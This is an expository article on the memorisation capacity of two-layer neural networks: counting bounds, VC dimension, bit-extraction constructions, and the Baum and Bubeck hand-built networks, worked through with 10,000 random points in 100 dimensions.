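# How many parameters a two-layer network needs to memorise random labelled points, and how close SGD gets to that bound

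## The memorisation problem and how its size is counted

A neural network memorises a set of examples when it gives the correct label for every one of them, whether or not the labels follow any rule. The memorisation problem is to find how large a network must be to do this for a given number of examples. Vershynin (2020), in *Memory Capacity of Neural Networks with Threshold and ReLU Activations*, traces the problem to work by Thomas Cover in 1965 and by Eric Baum, who studied networks with one hidden layer in 1988.

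Interest grew again when Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced the labels in standard image collections with random ones and found that ordinary image classifiers could fit those too. A perfect training score is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a network has learned anything that carries over to new data.

### The network and its parameters

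A two-layer network has one layer of hidden neurons between its input and its output. The input x is a list of d numbers. Each of the q hidden neurons has d weights of its own: neuron i multiplies the input by its weights w_i, number by number, adds up the products to get w_i · x, and applies a fixed function σ to the result. The output is a weighted sum over the neurons:

h(x) = u_1 σ(w_1 · x) + u_2 σ(w_2 · x) + … + u_q σ(w_q · x)

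The w_i are the hidden weights and the u_i are the output weights. The activation function σ has to be non-linear, because with a linear σ the network reduces to a single linear function of x with d coefficients, however many neurons it has. Two common choices are the threshold function, which is 1 for positive inputs and 0 otherwise, and the ReLU, max(0, t), which leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Many papers also include a bias for each neuron, a constant added to its weighted sum before σ is applied.

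The network has qd hidden weights and q output weights. When d is in the hundreds, the output weights and biases make up about 1% of the total or less, so the parameter count is usually simplified to p ≈ qd. Vershynin leaves them out for the same reason.

The running example is m = 10,000 points in d = 100 dimensions. One parameter per point then means about 100 hidden neurons, with 10,000 hidden weights and 100 output weights in total. Some papers state network size in neurons and others in parameters, and the two counts differ by a factor of about d. In the running example, a network with one neuron per point has about a million parameters, or about 100 per point.

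### Random points, and what it means to memorise one

The standard test data are m random labelled points. Each point is drawn uniformly from the unit sphere in d dimensions, and a fair coin flip decides whether its label is +1 or −1. *Neural Networks Learning and Memorization with (almost) no Over-Parameterization* (Daniely, 2019) uses this model, as does much of the related theory.

A network h memorises the point x_j with label y_j when its output has the right sign, that is, when y_j h(x_j) > 0. A network that always outputs +1 gets about half the points right, so only fractions clearly above one half are of interest. Theorems often concern memorising a fraction 1 − ε of the points. In the running example of 10,000 points, ε = 0.01 allows 100 errors, and memorising every point requires ε below 1/10,000.

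Stricter versions replace the coin tosses with arbitrary real numbers and require the network to output them exactly. An approximate version allows the sum of squared errors to be at most ε times the sum of squared labels. *Network size and weights size for memorization with two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues, 2020) covers both.

The memorisation capacity of a network is the largest number of points whose labels it can reproduce. Vershynin's definition requires that, for every possible assignment of labels to a "general" set of points, some setting of the weights reproduces those labels. The word "general" excludes special arrangements, such as all the points lying on one line. In that case the input has in effect a single dimension, and the other 99 weights of each neuron in the running example add no capacity.

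A common way to rule this out is to require general position, which means that no hyperplane contains more than d of the points. A hyperplane is a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space, such as a line in the plane. Any d points lie on some hyperplane, so the condition forbids only coincidental alignments of more than d points, and random points satisfy it with probability 1. Capacity therefore demands more than the better-known VC dimension, which requires only one favourable set of points.

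Fitting random labels is a slightly weaker requirement than this definition. There are 2^m ways to label m points, and a network that fits coin-toss labels with high probability must be able to fit most of them, though perhaps not all.

### Why the labels are random

Each point's label is set by a coin toss. Knowing 9,999 of the labels does not help predict the last one, so the weights have to hold information about every label. If the label were instead the sign of the point's first coordinate, a single linear function would fit ten thousand points or ten million, and the number of points fitted would not measure how much the network can store.

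The amount of information in the labels is also known exactly. A fair coin toss carries one bit, so the running example contains 10,000 bits of labels. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, extend this count to n random labels with V possible values, which contain n log₂ V bits. They measured a capacity of about 0.785 bits per parameter for small transformers, the type of network behind language models. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained larger transformers on random strings and measured about 3.6 bits per parameter. Neither figure transfers directly to two-layer networks, but the gap between them suggests that "one parameter per label" is not a precise rule.

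Zhang and colleagues demonstrated memorisation without learning in one of their experiments. They trained a network with a single hidden layer of 512 neurons and about 1.2 million parameters on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With random labels, it reached 99.34% accuracy on the training images and 10.61% on new ones, where guessing gives 10%. The same network trained with the true labels reached about 50% on new images.

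A network can memorise labels without storing each example separately. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, reasoned that if a network did store examples separately, the number of times it had to be trained on each one would not depend on how many unrelated examples were in the data. In their convolutional networks, that number fell as the data set grew. It fell even when the images were random pixels, at least with the batch size and learning rate held fixed. But this result is about training speed. The labels are still independent of one another, so a network that reproduces them all must still hold all their bits.

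### Training by stochastic gradient descent

Training needs a measure of how wrong the network is, called a loss. For labels of ±1 a common choice is the hinge loss,

loss = max(0, 1 − y h(x)).

The hinge loss is zero when the output has the right sign and a size of at least 1, and it grows linearly as the output moves in the wrong direction. A point whose output has the wrong sign has a loss of at least 1. So if the average loss over the m points is ε, at most a fraction ε of them can have the wrong sign, and an average below 1/m guarantees that the network has memorised every point. In the running example, that threshold is 0.0001.

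Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, starts from random weights and repeats one step many times. It picks a small random batch of the training points, computes the gradient of the batch's average loss (how that loss would change with each weight), and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. Theorems usually state the number of steps separately from the size of the network. Daniely's version of the algorithm returns the weights from a randomly chosen step instead of the last one.

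### Random points are nearly orthogonal

Several proofs about memorisation rely on the fact that two random directions in high-dimensional space are almost always close to perpendicular. For vectors of length 1, the inner product x · x′ is the cosine of the angle between them, so "nearly orthogonal" means that the inner product is close to 0.

The inner product of the two points is typically about 1/√d in size. Following *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), we can rotate the sphere so that one point is the north pole. The inner product is then one coordinate of the other point. The squares of that point's d coordinates add up to 1, so by symmetry each square averages 1/d. For d = 100, a typical inner product is about 0.1, which puts the angle between the points about six degrees from a right angle.

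Proofs usually need a bound that holds for all pairs at once, and 10,000 points form about 50 million pairs. The probability that a given pair has an inner product of size ε or more is at most 2 exp(−dε²/2); *Polaris* (2026), a paper on representing hierarchies of concepts, includes a proof. There are fewer than m²/2 pairs, so the probability that any of them reaches ε is at most m² exp(−dε²/2). This becomes small once ε is somewhat larger than 2√(log m / d), where log is the natural logarithm. With high probability, every inner product is therefore at most of order √(log m / d), so covering all the pairs loosens the bound by only a factor of √(log m).

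The estimate is sharp. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) showed that the largest inner product is about 2√(log m / d) when log m is small enough compared with d. The points in the running example are only mildly near-orthogonal. The formula gives a largest inner product of 0.61, and the paper's correction terms bring it closer to 0.5, so the closest pair among the 10,000 points is only about 60 degrees apart. Most pairs are much better separated, but a proof that relies on the worst pair needs d to be larger than 100 for its estimates to hold comfortably.

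Near-orthogonality helps because it keeps the points from interfering with one another. Add up all the points, each multiplied by its label, and use the sum as the weights of a single neuron:

w = y_1 x_1 + … + y_m x_m

The inner product of w with x_k is the correct label y_k plus interference from the other m − 1 points. Each of those points contributes a random sign times an inner product of about 1/√d, so the interference has a typical size of √(m/d). With 10 points in 100 dimensions, it is about 0.3, and the sign of the output is nearly always right. With 10,000 points in the same 100 dimensions, it is about 10, much larger than the label, so the sign is often wrong.

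Vershynin uses a version of this sum as the last stage of a deeper network, where the number of points is small compared with the dimension. When m is much larger than d, a proof has to suppress the interference another way, and Daniely's does so by raising the inner products to a high power. For their main theorem, Bubeck and colleagues assume that every inner product is of order 1/√d, up to logarithms. The points then need not be random, and the labels can be arbitrary.

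### Existence, training and proof

Saying that a network "needs" a certain number of parameters to memorise m points can mean three different things, and the resulting numbers can differ greatly.

The size needed for memorisation can mean the smallest size at which some setting of the weights gives the right labels. This depends on the network and the data, not on the training method. For two-layer networks and m randomly labelled points, a counting argument puts this size at about m parameters, up to logarithmic factors. The notation Õ allows for such factors, so Õ(m) means at most a constant times m times some power of log m. By contrast, *Memorization Capacity of Invariant Convolutional Neural Nets* (2026) cites a 2021 construction in which deep ReLU networks memorise m well-separated points with Õ(d + m^(2/3)) parameters, which is far fewer than one per point when m is large.

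SGD may fail to find suitable weights even when they exist, and the network size at which it succeeds depends on the starting weights, the learning rate, the loss and the length of training. *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?* (Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) reports that standard training methods fit far fewer samples than the network has parameters. *Exact full-RSB SAT/UNSAT transition in infinitely wide two-layer neural networks* (Annesi, Malatesta and Zamponi, 2024) calculates exactly how many random points per weight simplified models can fit, and reports that gradient descent fitted fewer points than that limit.

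Such gaps also occur outside gradient methods. *Ultrametric OGP* (2026) studies a single neuron whose weights can take only two values and must satisfy random constraints. Its estimates suggest that efficient algorithms stop finding solutions at about 1.6 constraints per weight, although solutions still exist beyond that point. A failed training run is therefore only weak evidence that no suitable weights exist.

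The last size is the one at which someone has proved that SGD succeeds. This is only an upper limit on what SGD needs, and for a long time it was a very loose one. According to Daniely, the best earlier proofs for common activation functions required about m² parameters. In the running example that is 100 million parameters, or a million neurons, whereas 100 neurons would give one parameter per point. Zhang and colleagues trained a network with 512 neurons and 1.2 million parameters that memorised almost all of its 50,000 training images, for which m² is 2.5 billion. Images in ten classes are not random points with two labels, but so large a gap suggests that the proofs overestimate what SGD needs.

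Daniely's theorem reduced the proved size to Õ(m/d) neurons, but Õ omits constants and logarithmic factors, which can be large at realistic sizes. The natural logarithm of 10,000 is about 9.2 and its square is about 85, so a bound of this form might mean 100 neurons in the running example or many thousands.

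## Why a two-layer network needs about one parameter per random label

A network of fixed size can produce only a limited number of labellings of m given points as its weights vary. If that number is below 2^m, the network cannot produce some labellings, and if it is far below 2^m, the network almost certainly cannot produce labels chosen by coin toss. Lower bounds on the size of a memorising network therefore come from counting the labellings it can produce. For a single neuron, an exact formula gives this count.

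### One neuron: two random points per weight

Take one neuron without a bias and use the sign of w · x as its output. The points on one side of the hyperplane w · x = 0 get the label +1, and the points on the other side get −1. Let C(m, d) be the number of labellings of m points that some choice of w produces. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, gave it as twice a sum of binomial coefficients:

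C(m, d) = 2 × [ binom(m−1, 0) + binom(m−1, 1) + … + binom(m−1, d−1) ]

The formula holds for points in general position. For hyperplanes through the origin, this means that any d of the points are linearly independent, which is almost surely true of random points. The result predates artificial neurons, and Cover traced its proof to the geometer Ludwig Schläfli, who counted the regions into which hyperplanes through the origin cut space.

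The proof adds the points one at a time. Suppose some w produces a given labelling of the first m points, and a new point x arrives. The labelling always extends to x with at least one of the two labels. It extends with both exactly when some hyperplane that produces the old labelling passes through x, because a slight tilt then puts x on either side. The weights of such a hyperplane are perpendicular to x, so they lie in a space of d − 1 dimensions, where they produce C(m, d−1) labellings. This gives the recurrence

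C(m+1, d) = C(m, d) + C(m, d−1)

and the formula follows from it, starting with C(1, d) = 2.

Dividing C(m, d) by 2^m gives the probability that a single neuron can fit coin-toss labels. This equals the probability of getting at most d − 1 heads in m − 1 tosses of a fair coin. When m = 2d, there are 2d − 1 tosses, so exactly one of heads and tails comes up at most d − 1 times. By symmetry, the probability is one half.

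In 100 dimensions, a neuron can fit 160 randomly labelled points with probability 99.9%, 200 points with probability 50%, and 240 points with probability about 0.5%. The drop becomes steeper as the dimension grows. Cover concluded that a neuron has a natural capacity of two random points per weight, which agreed with earlier experiments. A neuron has almost no chance of fitting the 10,000 points of the running example, because it can produce only about 2^798 of the 2^10,000 possible labellings.

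Cover's argument requires only that w · x be linear in the weights, so the inputs to the neuron can be any fixed functions of the point. The same formula therefore counts the labellings that spheres or quadratic surfaces produce. It also applies to a two-layer network whose hidden weights stay at their random starting values while only the q output weights vary. Such a network can fit at most about 2q randomly labelled points. Fitting 10,000 points would take about 5,000 hidden neurons, whose 500,000 weights would not depend on the labels. The hidden weights also have to vary for the network to come close to one parameter per label.

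### Counting the labellings of a two-layer network

When the hidden weights vary, the output is no longer linear in the weights, but for ReLU neurons it is still a polynomial in pieces. Call neuron i "on" for the point x_j when w_i · x_j is positive. For any fixed choice of which neurons are on for which points, the output is

h(x_j) = the sum of u_i (w_i · x_j) over the neurons that are on for x_j

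The coordinates of x_j are fixed numbers, so every term is an output weight times a hidden weight times a constant, and the output is a polynomial of degree 2 in the p weights. The number of labellings is at most the number of on/off patterns times the largest number of labellings that the polynomials can produce within any one pattern.

Cover's formula bounds the number of on/off patterns. A neuron's pattern over the m points is a labelling by a hyperplane through the origin, so one neuron has at most C(m, d) patterns, and q neurons together have at most C(m, d)^q.

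For the polynomials, picture the space of all possible weights, which has p dimensions. Each point x_j defines a surface in this space on which h(x_j) = 0, and the sign of the output at x_j changes only where the weights cross that surface. The m surfaces cut the space into regions, and each region has one labelling. Hugh Warren bounded the number of such regions in 1968. In the version that Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, use, m polynomials of degree at most D in p variables have at most 2(2emD/p)^p combinations of signs, provided that p is at most m. Here e is 2.718…, the base of the natural logarithm. For D = 2 this becomes 2(4em/p)^p. The number K of labellings that the network can produce on m points therefore satisfies

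K ≤ C(m, d)^q × 2(4em/p)^p

In the running example, a network with six hidden neurons has 606 parameters. The on/off patterns contribute a factor of about 2^4,786 and the polynomials a factor of about 2^4,538, so the network can produce at most about 2^9,324 labellings of the 10,000 points. The chance that it can produce a labelling chosen by coin tosses is therefore less than 2^−675. With seven neurons, the bound exceeds 2^10,000, the total number of possible labellings, so it no longer rules any out.

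The general statement comes from taking logarithms. A network that can produce all 2^m labellings must satisfy

m ≤ q log₂ C(m, d) + p log₂(4em/p) + 1

Warren's theorem with D = 1 shows that log₂ C(m, d) is at most d log₂(2em/d) + 1. Since qd is less than p, the whole right-hand side is at most a constant times p log m. So p must be at least of order m / log m.

Seven neurons is far fewer than the 100 that would give one parameter per point, and Eric Baum's hand-built threshold network of 1988 uses 100. Much of the difference arises because the formula multiplies the on/off patterns by the sign combinations as though every pattern led to new labellings, when many patterns lead to the same ones. The logarithm also seems unnecessary for random points, because the exact capacity of simplified two-layer networks approaches about 2.65 points per weight as they grow.

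### Getting only some of the labels right

Daniely notes that a network still needs about m parameters, up to logarithmic factors, to fit even slightly more than half of m random labels. This follows from the sign-pattern count with one more step.

If the true labels are drawn by coin toss, the probability that a fixed labelling disagrees with them on at most a fraction ε of the points, for ε below one half, is at most 2^(−m(1 − H(ε))). Here H(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1−ε) log₂(1−ε) is the binary entropy, which rises from 0 at ε = 0 to 1 at ε = 1/2. The network can produce K labellings, so the probability that at least one of them comes this close is at most K · 2^(−m(1 − H(ε))). For the network to have a reasonable chance of fitting all but a fraction ε of the labels, log₂ K must be at least about m(1 − H(ε)), compared with m when no errors are allowed.

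For 10,000 points in 100 dimensions this gives:

| Labels correct | Bits required | Fewest neurons the count allows |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 290 | 1 |
| 75% | 1,887 | 2 |
| 90% | 5,310 | 4 |
| 99% | 9,192 | 6 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 7 |

For any fixed fraction above one half, the number of bits required is a fixed share of m, so p must still grow at least as fast as m / log m. In terms of growth rate, fitting slightly more than half of the labels therefore needs about as many parameters as fitting all of them. The share shrinks quickly near one half, however, and fitting a fraction 1/2 + γ of the labels requires only about 2.9γ²m bits when γ is small.

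A single neuron achieves this saving when its weights are the sum of all the points, each multiplied by its label. In the running example, the interference from the other points is about ten times as large as the label, yet the neuron's output still has the right sign about 54% of the time, with only 100 weights for 10,000 labels. Daniely's remark therefore concerns a fixed margin above one half, not one that shrinks as m grows.

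### The best and the worst sets of points

The bound on K holds for every set of m points, because points outside general position have no more separable labellings than points in general position. It therefore limits the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of points the network can shatter, meaning that it can produce every labelling of them.

Bartlett and colleagues extended the count to networks with any number of layers. They split the space of weights into regions within which each neuron of the first hidden layer stays either on or off for each point, then split each region again for every later layer up to the output. In a ReLU network, the input to a neuron depends on all the weights in the layers before it, so weights near the input are counted again in Warren's bound at each later layer. With L layers, a weight can count up to L times, and the VC dimension is at most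 of order p L log p.

This formula counts the output as a layer, so a two-layer network has L = 2. Almost all of the network's parameters are hidden weights, which the formula counts twice, once for the on/off patterns and once for the output. With Bartlett and colleagues' constants, a network with 100 neurons in 100 dimensions cannot shatter any set of more than about 267,000 points, or 26 points per parameter.

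The factor L comes from the ReLU. A threshold neuron outputs a constant 0 or 1 within each region, so the weights before it are not counted again, and the VC dimension of threshold networks stays at order p log p however many layers they have. For ReLU networks with enough layers, the factor cannot be removed, because Bartlett and colleagues built such networks with a VC dimension of order p L log(p/L), close to their upper bound.

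Those networks shatter one set of points chosen for the purpose. Memorisation capacity concerns sets that nobody has chosen, and the number of points can then be very different. *Remarks on Interpolation and Recognition Using Neural Nets* defines an intermediate measure, the largest size at which every set either can be shattered or has a shatterable set arbitrarily close to it. This ignores coincidental alignments that a tiny shift of the points would remove. To show that a network's measure is below a given size, one has to find a set of that size that the network cannot shatter even after any sufficiently small shift of its points.

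Sontag (1997), in *Shattering All Sets of K Points in 'General Position' Requires (k-1)/2 Parameters*, proved that for a wide range of networks with n parameters, there are sets of 2n + 2 points for which the network cannot produce every labelling, and the same is true of all sets near them. A network therefore needs at least (k − 1)/2 parameters to produce every labelling of every set of k points in general position. Sontag proved this for analytic functions, which are roughly those smooth enough to have a power series. He proved a slightly weaker version for functions made of analytic pieces, such as ReLU networks.

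With 10,000 points, the bound is about 5,000 parameters, or 50 neurons in a two-layer network. Unlike the bound from the sign-pattern count, it has no logarithm and does not weaken with depth. But the theorem concerns the worst sets of points, and it does not give the probability that a random set is one of them. For deep networks, random points are much easier to memorise than the worst ones.

### Packing many labels into one weight

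In principle, a single parameter can hold any amount of information. In a textbook example, the classifier sign(sin(wx)) has one parameter, w, yet it can produce any labelling of the points 1/10, 1/100, 1/1,000 and so on. The digits of w encode the labels, and w can have as many digits as there are points. Multiplying w by 1/10, 1/100 or 1/1,000 moves a different digit to the position that decides the sign.

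A sine wave changes sign infinitely often, and a ReLU network of fixed size does not, so it has to read the digits one at a time. Suppose the weights contain a number b between 0 and 1 whose binary digits are the labels, with 1 for a label of +1 and 0 for −1:

b = 0.b₁b₂b₃…

The first digit b₁ is 1 exactly when b is at least 1/2. A few ReLU neurons can test this. Their output has a steep ramp instead of a jump, but b has a limited number of digits, so a steep enough ramp fits into the gap between possible values. The remaining digits are 2b − b₁ = 0.b₂b₃…, and the next layers can repeat the procedure to read b₂. Bartlett and colleagues also used this technique, called bit extraction, for their lower bound.

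Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, used it to build a network that memorises any m points, as long as no two are too close together. The network has 12 neurons per layer, a depth of about √m, and about √m parameters up to logarithmic factors. The construction has three parts.

The network first projects the points onto a line and stretches the line until any two points are at least 2 apart. The whole-number part of a point's position then identifies the point. In the running example, the closest pair of points is about 1 apart, and Vardi and colleagues' formula gives a line length of about 18 billion, so each position takes 35 bits.

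The next layers divide the line into about √(m log m) blocks with √(m / log m) points in each. For 10,000 points, this means about 365 blocks of 27 or 28 points. The network's weights include two large whole numbers for each block. One is formed by writing the positions of the block's points one after another, and the other by doing the same with their labels. For each input point, the network looks up the two numbers for the point's block.

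The remaining layers read the two numbers piece by piece. They extract each position, compare it with the input's position, and output that position's label if the two match. Only one position in the block can match, so the output is the right label.

The network can have fewer parameters than labels because it uses very long numbers. In the running example, the string of positions for one block has about 950 bits, whereas an ordinary 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant bits. All the blocks together hold some 350,000 bits of positions to encode 10,000 bits of labels.

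Vardi and colleagues proved that a network with far fewer weights than labels needs many bits per weight. If a network has a fixed layout and p weights of B bits each, there are at most 2^(pB) settings of the weights, so producing all 2^m labellings requires pB ≥ m. If the wiring between the neurons can vary too, it adds about log p bits per weight. With 32-bit weights, a network of any depth needs at least 313 weights to memorise 10,000 labels. With only 100 weights, it needs at least 100 bits per weight. Vardi and colleagues also showed that a network with about m/B weights of about B bits each can memorise m labelled points, up to logarithmic factors, for any B up to √m. They left open whether SGD can find these weights.

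### Trading width for depth

A network that is 12 neurons wide and extremely deep is at one end of a range of depths. Vardi and colleagues also showed that a network of depth about L can memorise m separated points with about m/L parameters, again up to logarithmic factors. This matches the VC-dimension bound, which requires at least order m / (L log m) parameters.

Yang and Yang (2026), in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*, worked out the exchange in more detail. They consider m points in a ball of radius 1, with a distance of at least δ between any two and one of C possible labels on each. The dimension d is fixed. A ReLU network of width W, with L hidden layers, can memorise any such data set when

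W² L² log W is of order m (log(1/δ) + log C)

If δ shrinks no faster than a power of 1/m, the logarithms on the right are at most of order log m. When the width also grows as a power of m, log W cancels them, and W²L² of order m is enough. For two labels, Yang and Yang proved that W²L² must be at least of order m / log m, so their networks are within a logarithmic factor of the smallest possible.

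A fully connected network of width W and depth L has about W²L parameters. When W²L² = m, this is m/L, so using a tenth of the parameters takes ten times the depth. Ignoring constants, memorising 10,000 points would take 1,000 parameters at width 10 and depth 10, or about 100 at constant width and depth 100.

The separation δ between the closest points matters because the network has to store the points' positions. In the construction of Yang and Yang, each position takes about log(1/δ) bits beyond a term that depends on m and d. If δ is around e^(−m), a single position takes about m bits, and packing the labels tightly saves nothing. Siegel (2023), in *Sharp Lower Bounds on Interpolation by Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that in this regime even deep networks need a number of parameters proportional to m. Networks with √m parameters exist only for well-separated points, so they don't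 contradict Sontag's theorem, which covers all sets in general position, including those with points extremely close together.

Random points on the sphere are well separated in this sense. The 10,000 points in the running example are about as far apart as the construction could require, so a deep network could memorise them with far fewer than 10,000 parameters.

When labels can be any real number, exact memorisation takes at least m parameters at any depth and any separation, by a short argument from earlier work that Yang and Yang describe. As the p weights vary, the m outputs trace out a set of at most p dimensions. This holds because a ReLU network's outputs change smoothly enough with its weights; without that smoothness, the outputs could fill a space with more dimensions than there are parameters. The possible label lists fill m dimensions, so p must be at least m.

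For real-valued labels, then, a two-layer network needs at least one parameter per label, with no constant or logarithmic factor in the bound. In the running example, 99 hidden neurons give the network 9,999 parameters, one too few for 10,000 labels, so it needs at least 100 hidden neurons.

### Why two layers cannot do this

Bit extraction reads digits in sequence through successive layers, so a network with one hidden layer can't do it. Along any straight line through the input space, the output of a two-layer ReLU network with q hidden neurons consists of straight segments with at most q bends, since each neuron adds at most one.

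The last binary digit of a whole number between 0 and 2^k − 1 alternates between 0 and 1 as the number increases, so a network that computes it must have an output that crosses 1/2 at least 2^k − 1 times. An output with q bends has at most q + 1 straight segments, and each can cross 1/2 only once. A two-layer network with 100 neurons can therefore do this for numbers of at most six binary digits, because seven digits would require 127 crossings and the network can make at most 101.

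The same 100 neurons can produce far more segments when arranged in 50 layers of two. Two ReLU neurons can produce a triangle-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Feeding the output of one triangle into the next doubles the number of segments with each layer, so 50 layers give 2^50 segments. Vardi and colleagues adapted this function, which Matus Telgarsky had introduced to show the advantages of depth, for the reading stage of their network. More generally, Bartlett and colleagues proved that a network with L layers and p parameters can read the last digit of a number only if the number has at most order L log(p/L) digits, which is order log p for two layers.

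The sign-pattern count rules out a two-layer network storing its labels in some other way, without reading digits in sequence. Warren's theorem treats the weights as exact real numbers, so the limit of 2^9,324 labellings for six hidden neurons holds at any precision. Weights with more digits let a deep network use only about √m parameters, but a two-layer network still needs at least order m / log m.

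## Hand-built networks that come close to the minimum

The counting bound rules out networks that are too small, such as a ReLU network with six hidden neurons in the running example, but it does not show how to build one that works. The easiest construction uses one neuron per point. Bubeck and colleagues show that m neurons can produce any m real labels on m distinct points, as long as the activation function is not a polynomial. A neuron's outputs on the m points form a list of m numbers. Across all choices of weights, these lists span the m-dimensional space, so some m of them form a basis, and the output weights can combine that basis into the list of labels. In the running example, this construction uses about a million parameters.

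Most of those parameters are unnecessary. In their 2016 paper on random labels, Zhang and colleagues gave all the ReLU neurons the same hidden weights and varied only the biases and output weights. Their network projects the points onto a line and fits the labels with a curve made of straight segments, with one bend per neuron. It has 2m + d distinct parameters, as Yang and Yang note, which is 20,100 in the running example.

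The network still has 10,000 neurons, and for arbitrary points that number cannot be much smaller. Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018), in *Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers*, proved that some sets of m distinct labelled points cannot be memorised by any two-layer ReLU network with fewer than m − 2 neurons. One example is a set of points along a line with labels that zigzag, because each neuron adds only one bend. A construction with about m/d neurons has to exclude such arrangements and use all d dimensions of the input.

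### Baum's construction

Eric Baum's *On the capabilities of multilayer perceptrons* (1988) lowers the number of threshold neurons from the m − 1 of earlier results to ⌈m/d⌉ by assuming that the points are in general position. The hyperplane through any d of the points then misses all the others, so a network can handle d points at a time.

Bubeck and colleagues give a version of the construction that starts with the rarer of the two labels, which at most m/2 points have. Divide those points into groups of d, and for each group find the hyperplane a · x = b that passes through it. Two threshold neurons then isolate the group:

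σ(a · x − b + τ) − σ(a · x − b − τ)

The first neuron switches on just before the hyperplane and the second just after it. Their difference is 1 inside a slab of thickness 2τ around the hyperplane (if a has length 1) and 0 elsewhere. If τ is small enough, the slab contains the group's d points and no other data points. The sum over all the slabs is 1 at every data point with the rarer label and 0 at every other data point. One more neuron with a constant output shifts the sum by 1/2, so the sign of the output gives the label.

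In the running example, at most 5,000 points have the rarer label. They form at most 50 groups, so the network needs 100 neurons for the slabs and one for the shift. With biases and output weights, it has about 10,300 parameters, or roughly one per label. The two neurons in each pair share their hidden weights and differ only in the bias, so only about 5,000 weights are distinct, which is close to the 5,000 parameters that Sontag's theorem requires for 10,000 points.

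Baum also showed that some labellings need ⌈m/d⌉ threshold neurons. Suppose the points lie along the curve (t, t², …, t^d) and their labels alternate. On this curve, w · x plus a bias is a polynomial in t of degree at most d, so one neuron's hyperplane crosses the curve at most d times. The output can change only where some neuron switches, so q neurons allow at most qd sign changes. Ten thousand alternating labels require 9,999 sign changes, which takes 100 neurons when d = 100. Random points are arranged less unfavourably, so a smaller network may be able to memorise them.

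Threshold networks can also store more than one label per weight when each point has several labels. For points with e binary labels each, Baum built a network with ⌊4m/d⌋ × ⌈e/⌊log₂(m/d)⌋⌉ hidden neurons, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and ⌈ ⌉ rounding up. With six labels per point in the running example, this construction uses 400 hidden neurons and about 43,000 parameters to reproduce 60,000 labels. The gain grows with the logarithm of m/d, so for networks with many outputs the logarithm in the counting bound reflects a real increase in capacity.

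### The ReLU version

A threshold neuron outputs only 0 or 1, so a slab gives every point in its group the same value. Bubeck and colleagues replaced the threshold neurons with ReLU neurons and obtained a slab on which the output is a linear function of x. This lets the network fit arbitrary real labels. The building block is what they call a derivative neuron, which consists of two ReLU neurons with almost the same weights:

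g(x) = [ReLU((a + δv) · x − b) − ReLU(a · x − b)] / δ

Here v is a list of d numbers and δ is a small positive number. Where a · x is below b, both neurons are off and g(x) is 0. Where a · x is above b, both are on, the terms a · x − b cancel, and g(x) = v · x. The formula fails only for points so close to the hyperplane that the extra term δv · x leaves one neuron on and the other off. Bubeck and colleagues avoid this by setting δ to half the smallest value of |a · x_j − b| / |v · x_j| over the data points. As δ shrinks, g approaches the derivative of the neuron's output as its weights move in the direction v, hence the name.

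Suppose two derivative neurons have the same a and v, but the first bends at b − τ and the second at b + τ. Subtracting the second from the first gives v · x inside the slab, where only the first is on. The result is 0 below the slab, where both are 0, and above it, where both equal v · x and cancel. Four ReLU neurons therefore apply a linear function to the d points of one group and output 0 on all the other data points.

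The last step is to choose v so that v · x_j = y_j for each of the d points in the group. These d linear equations in d unknowns have a solution when the points are linearly independent, which is true of random points with probability 1. The whole network has 4⌈m/d⌉ neurons.

This construction groups all the points regardless of label, so the running example has 100 groups and 400 neurons, with 40,000 hidden weights and 40,800 parameters in total. The hyperplanes depend only on the points, and the labels affect only v. Fitting real-valued labels exactly takes about one parameter per label, so the network is within a factor of about four of the smallest possible.

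Yun and colleagues had earlier proved a similar result for classification. A two-layer ReLU network with at least 4m/d + 4C neurons can memorise m points in C classes if the points are in general position. Half as many neurons suffice with the hard-tanh activation, which is linear between −1 and 1 and constant outside. The ReLU figure is double because it takes two ReLU neurons to imitate one hard-tanh neuron. For the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, which have 3,072 numbers each, the formula gives 106 ReLU neurons, compared with 512 in the network that Zhang and colleagues trained on random labels. Real images may not be in general position, but adding tiny random noise to each image puts them there with probability 1.

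### Memorisation from the rank of the Jacobian

For smooth activation functions, a different argument shows that suitable weights exist but doesn't construct them. It uses the Jacobian of the network on m points, a matrix with one row for each point and one column for each hidden weight. Each entry is the derivative of the output on that point with respect to that weight. In the row for x_j, the d columns for neuron i hold u_i σ′(w_i · x_j) times the coordinates of x_j. If the matrix has rank m, meaning that no row is a linear combination of the others, small changes to the hidden weights can move the m outputs in any direction.

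Suppose the Jacobian has rank m at the weights W₀. Let F(W₀) be the list of outputs there and y the list of labels. Some nearby weights W move the outputs a small fraction ε of the way towards the labels, so that F(W) = F(W₀) + ε(y − F(W₀)). Solving for y gives

y = (1/ε) F(W) − ((1 − ε)/ε) F(W₀)

The right-hand side is itself a two-layer network, twice as wide as the first, and its outputs are exactly the labels. Half its neurons have the weights W, the other half have W₀, and the factors 1/ε and (1 − ε)/ε go into the output weights.

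A table of rank m needs at least m columns, so each half of the network needs at least m hidden weights. Madden and Thrampoulidis (2023), in *Memory capacity of two layer neural networks with smooth activations*, proved that m hidden weights per half are also enough for all sets of points except a set of measure zero. For these points, a two-layer network with an even number q of neurons can fit any real labels if qd ≥ 2m.

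Their proof uses the fact that the rank is below m only if every m × m determinant taken from the table is zero. The sum of the squares of these determinants is an analytic function of the weights and the points, and an analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. Madden and Thrampoulidis therefore only had to show that the sum is nonzero somewhere, which they did by comparing coefficients in its power series.

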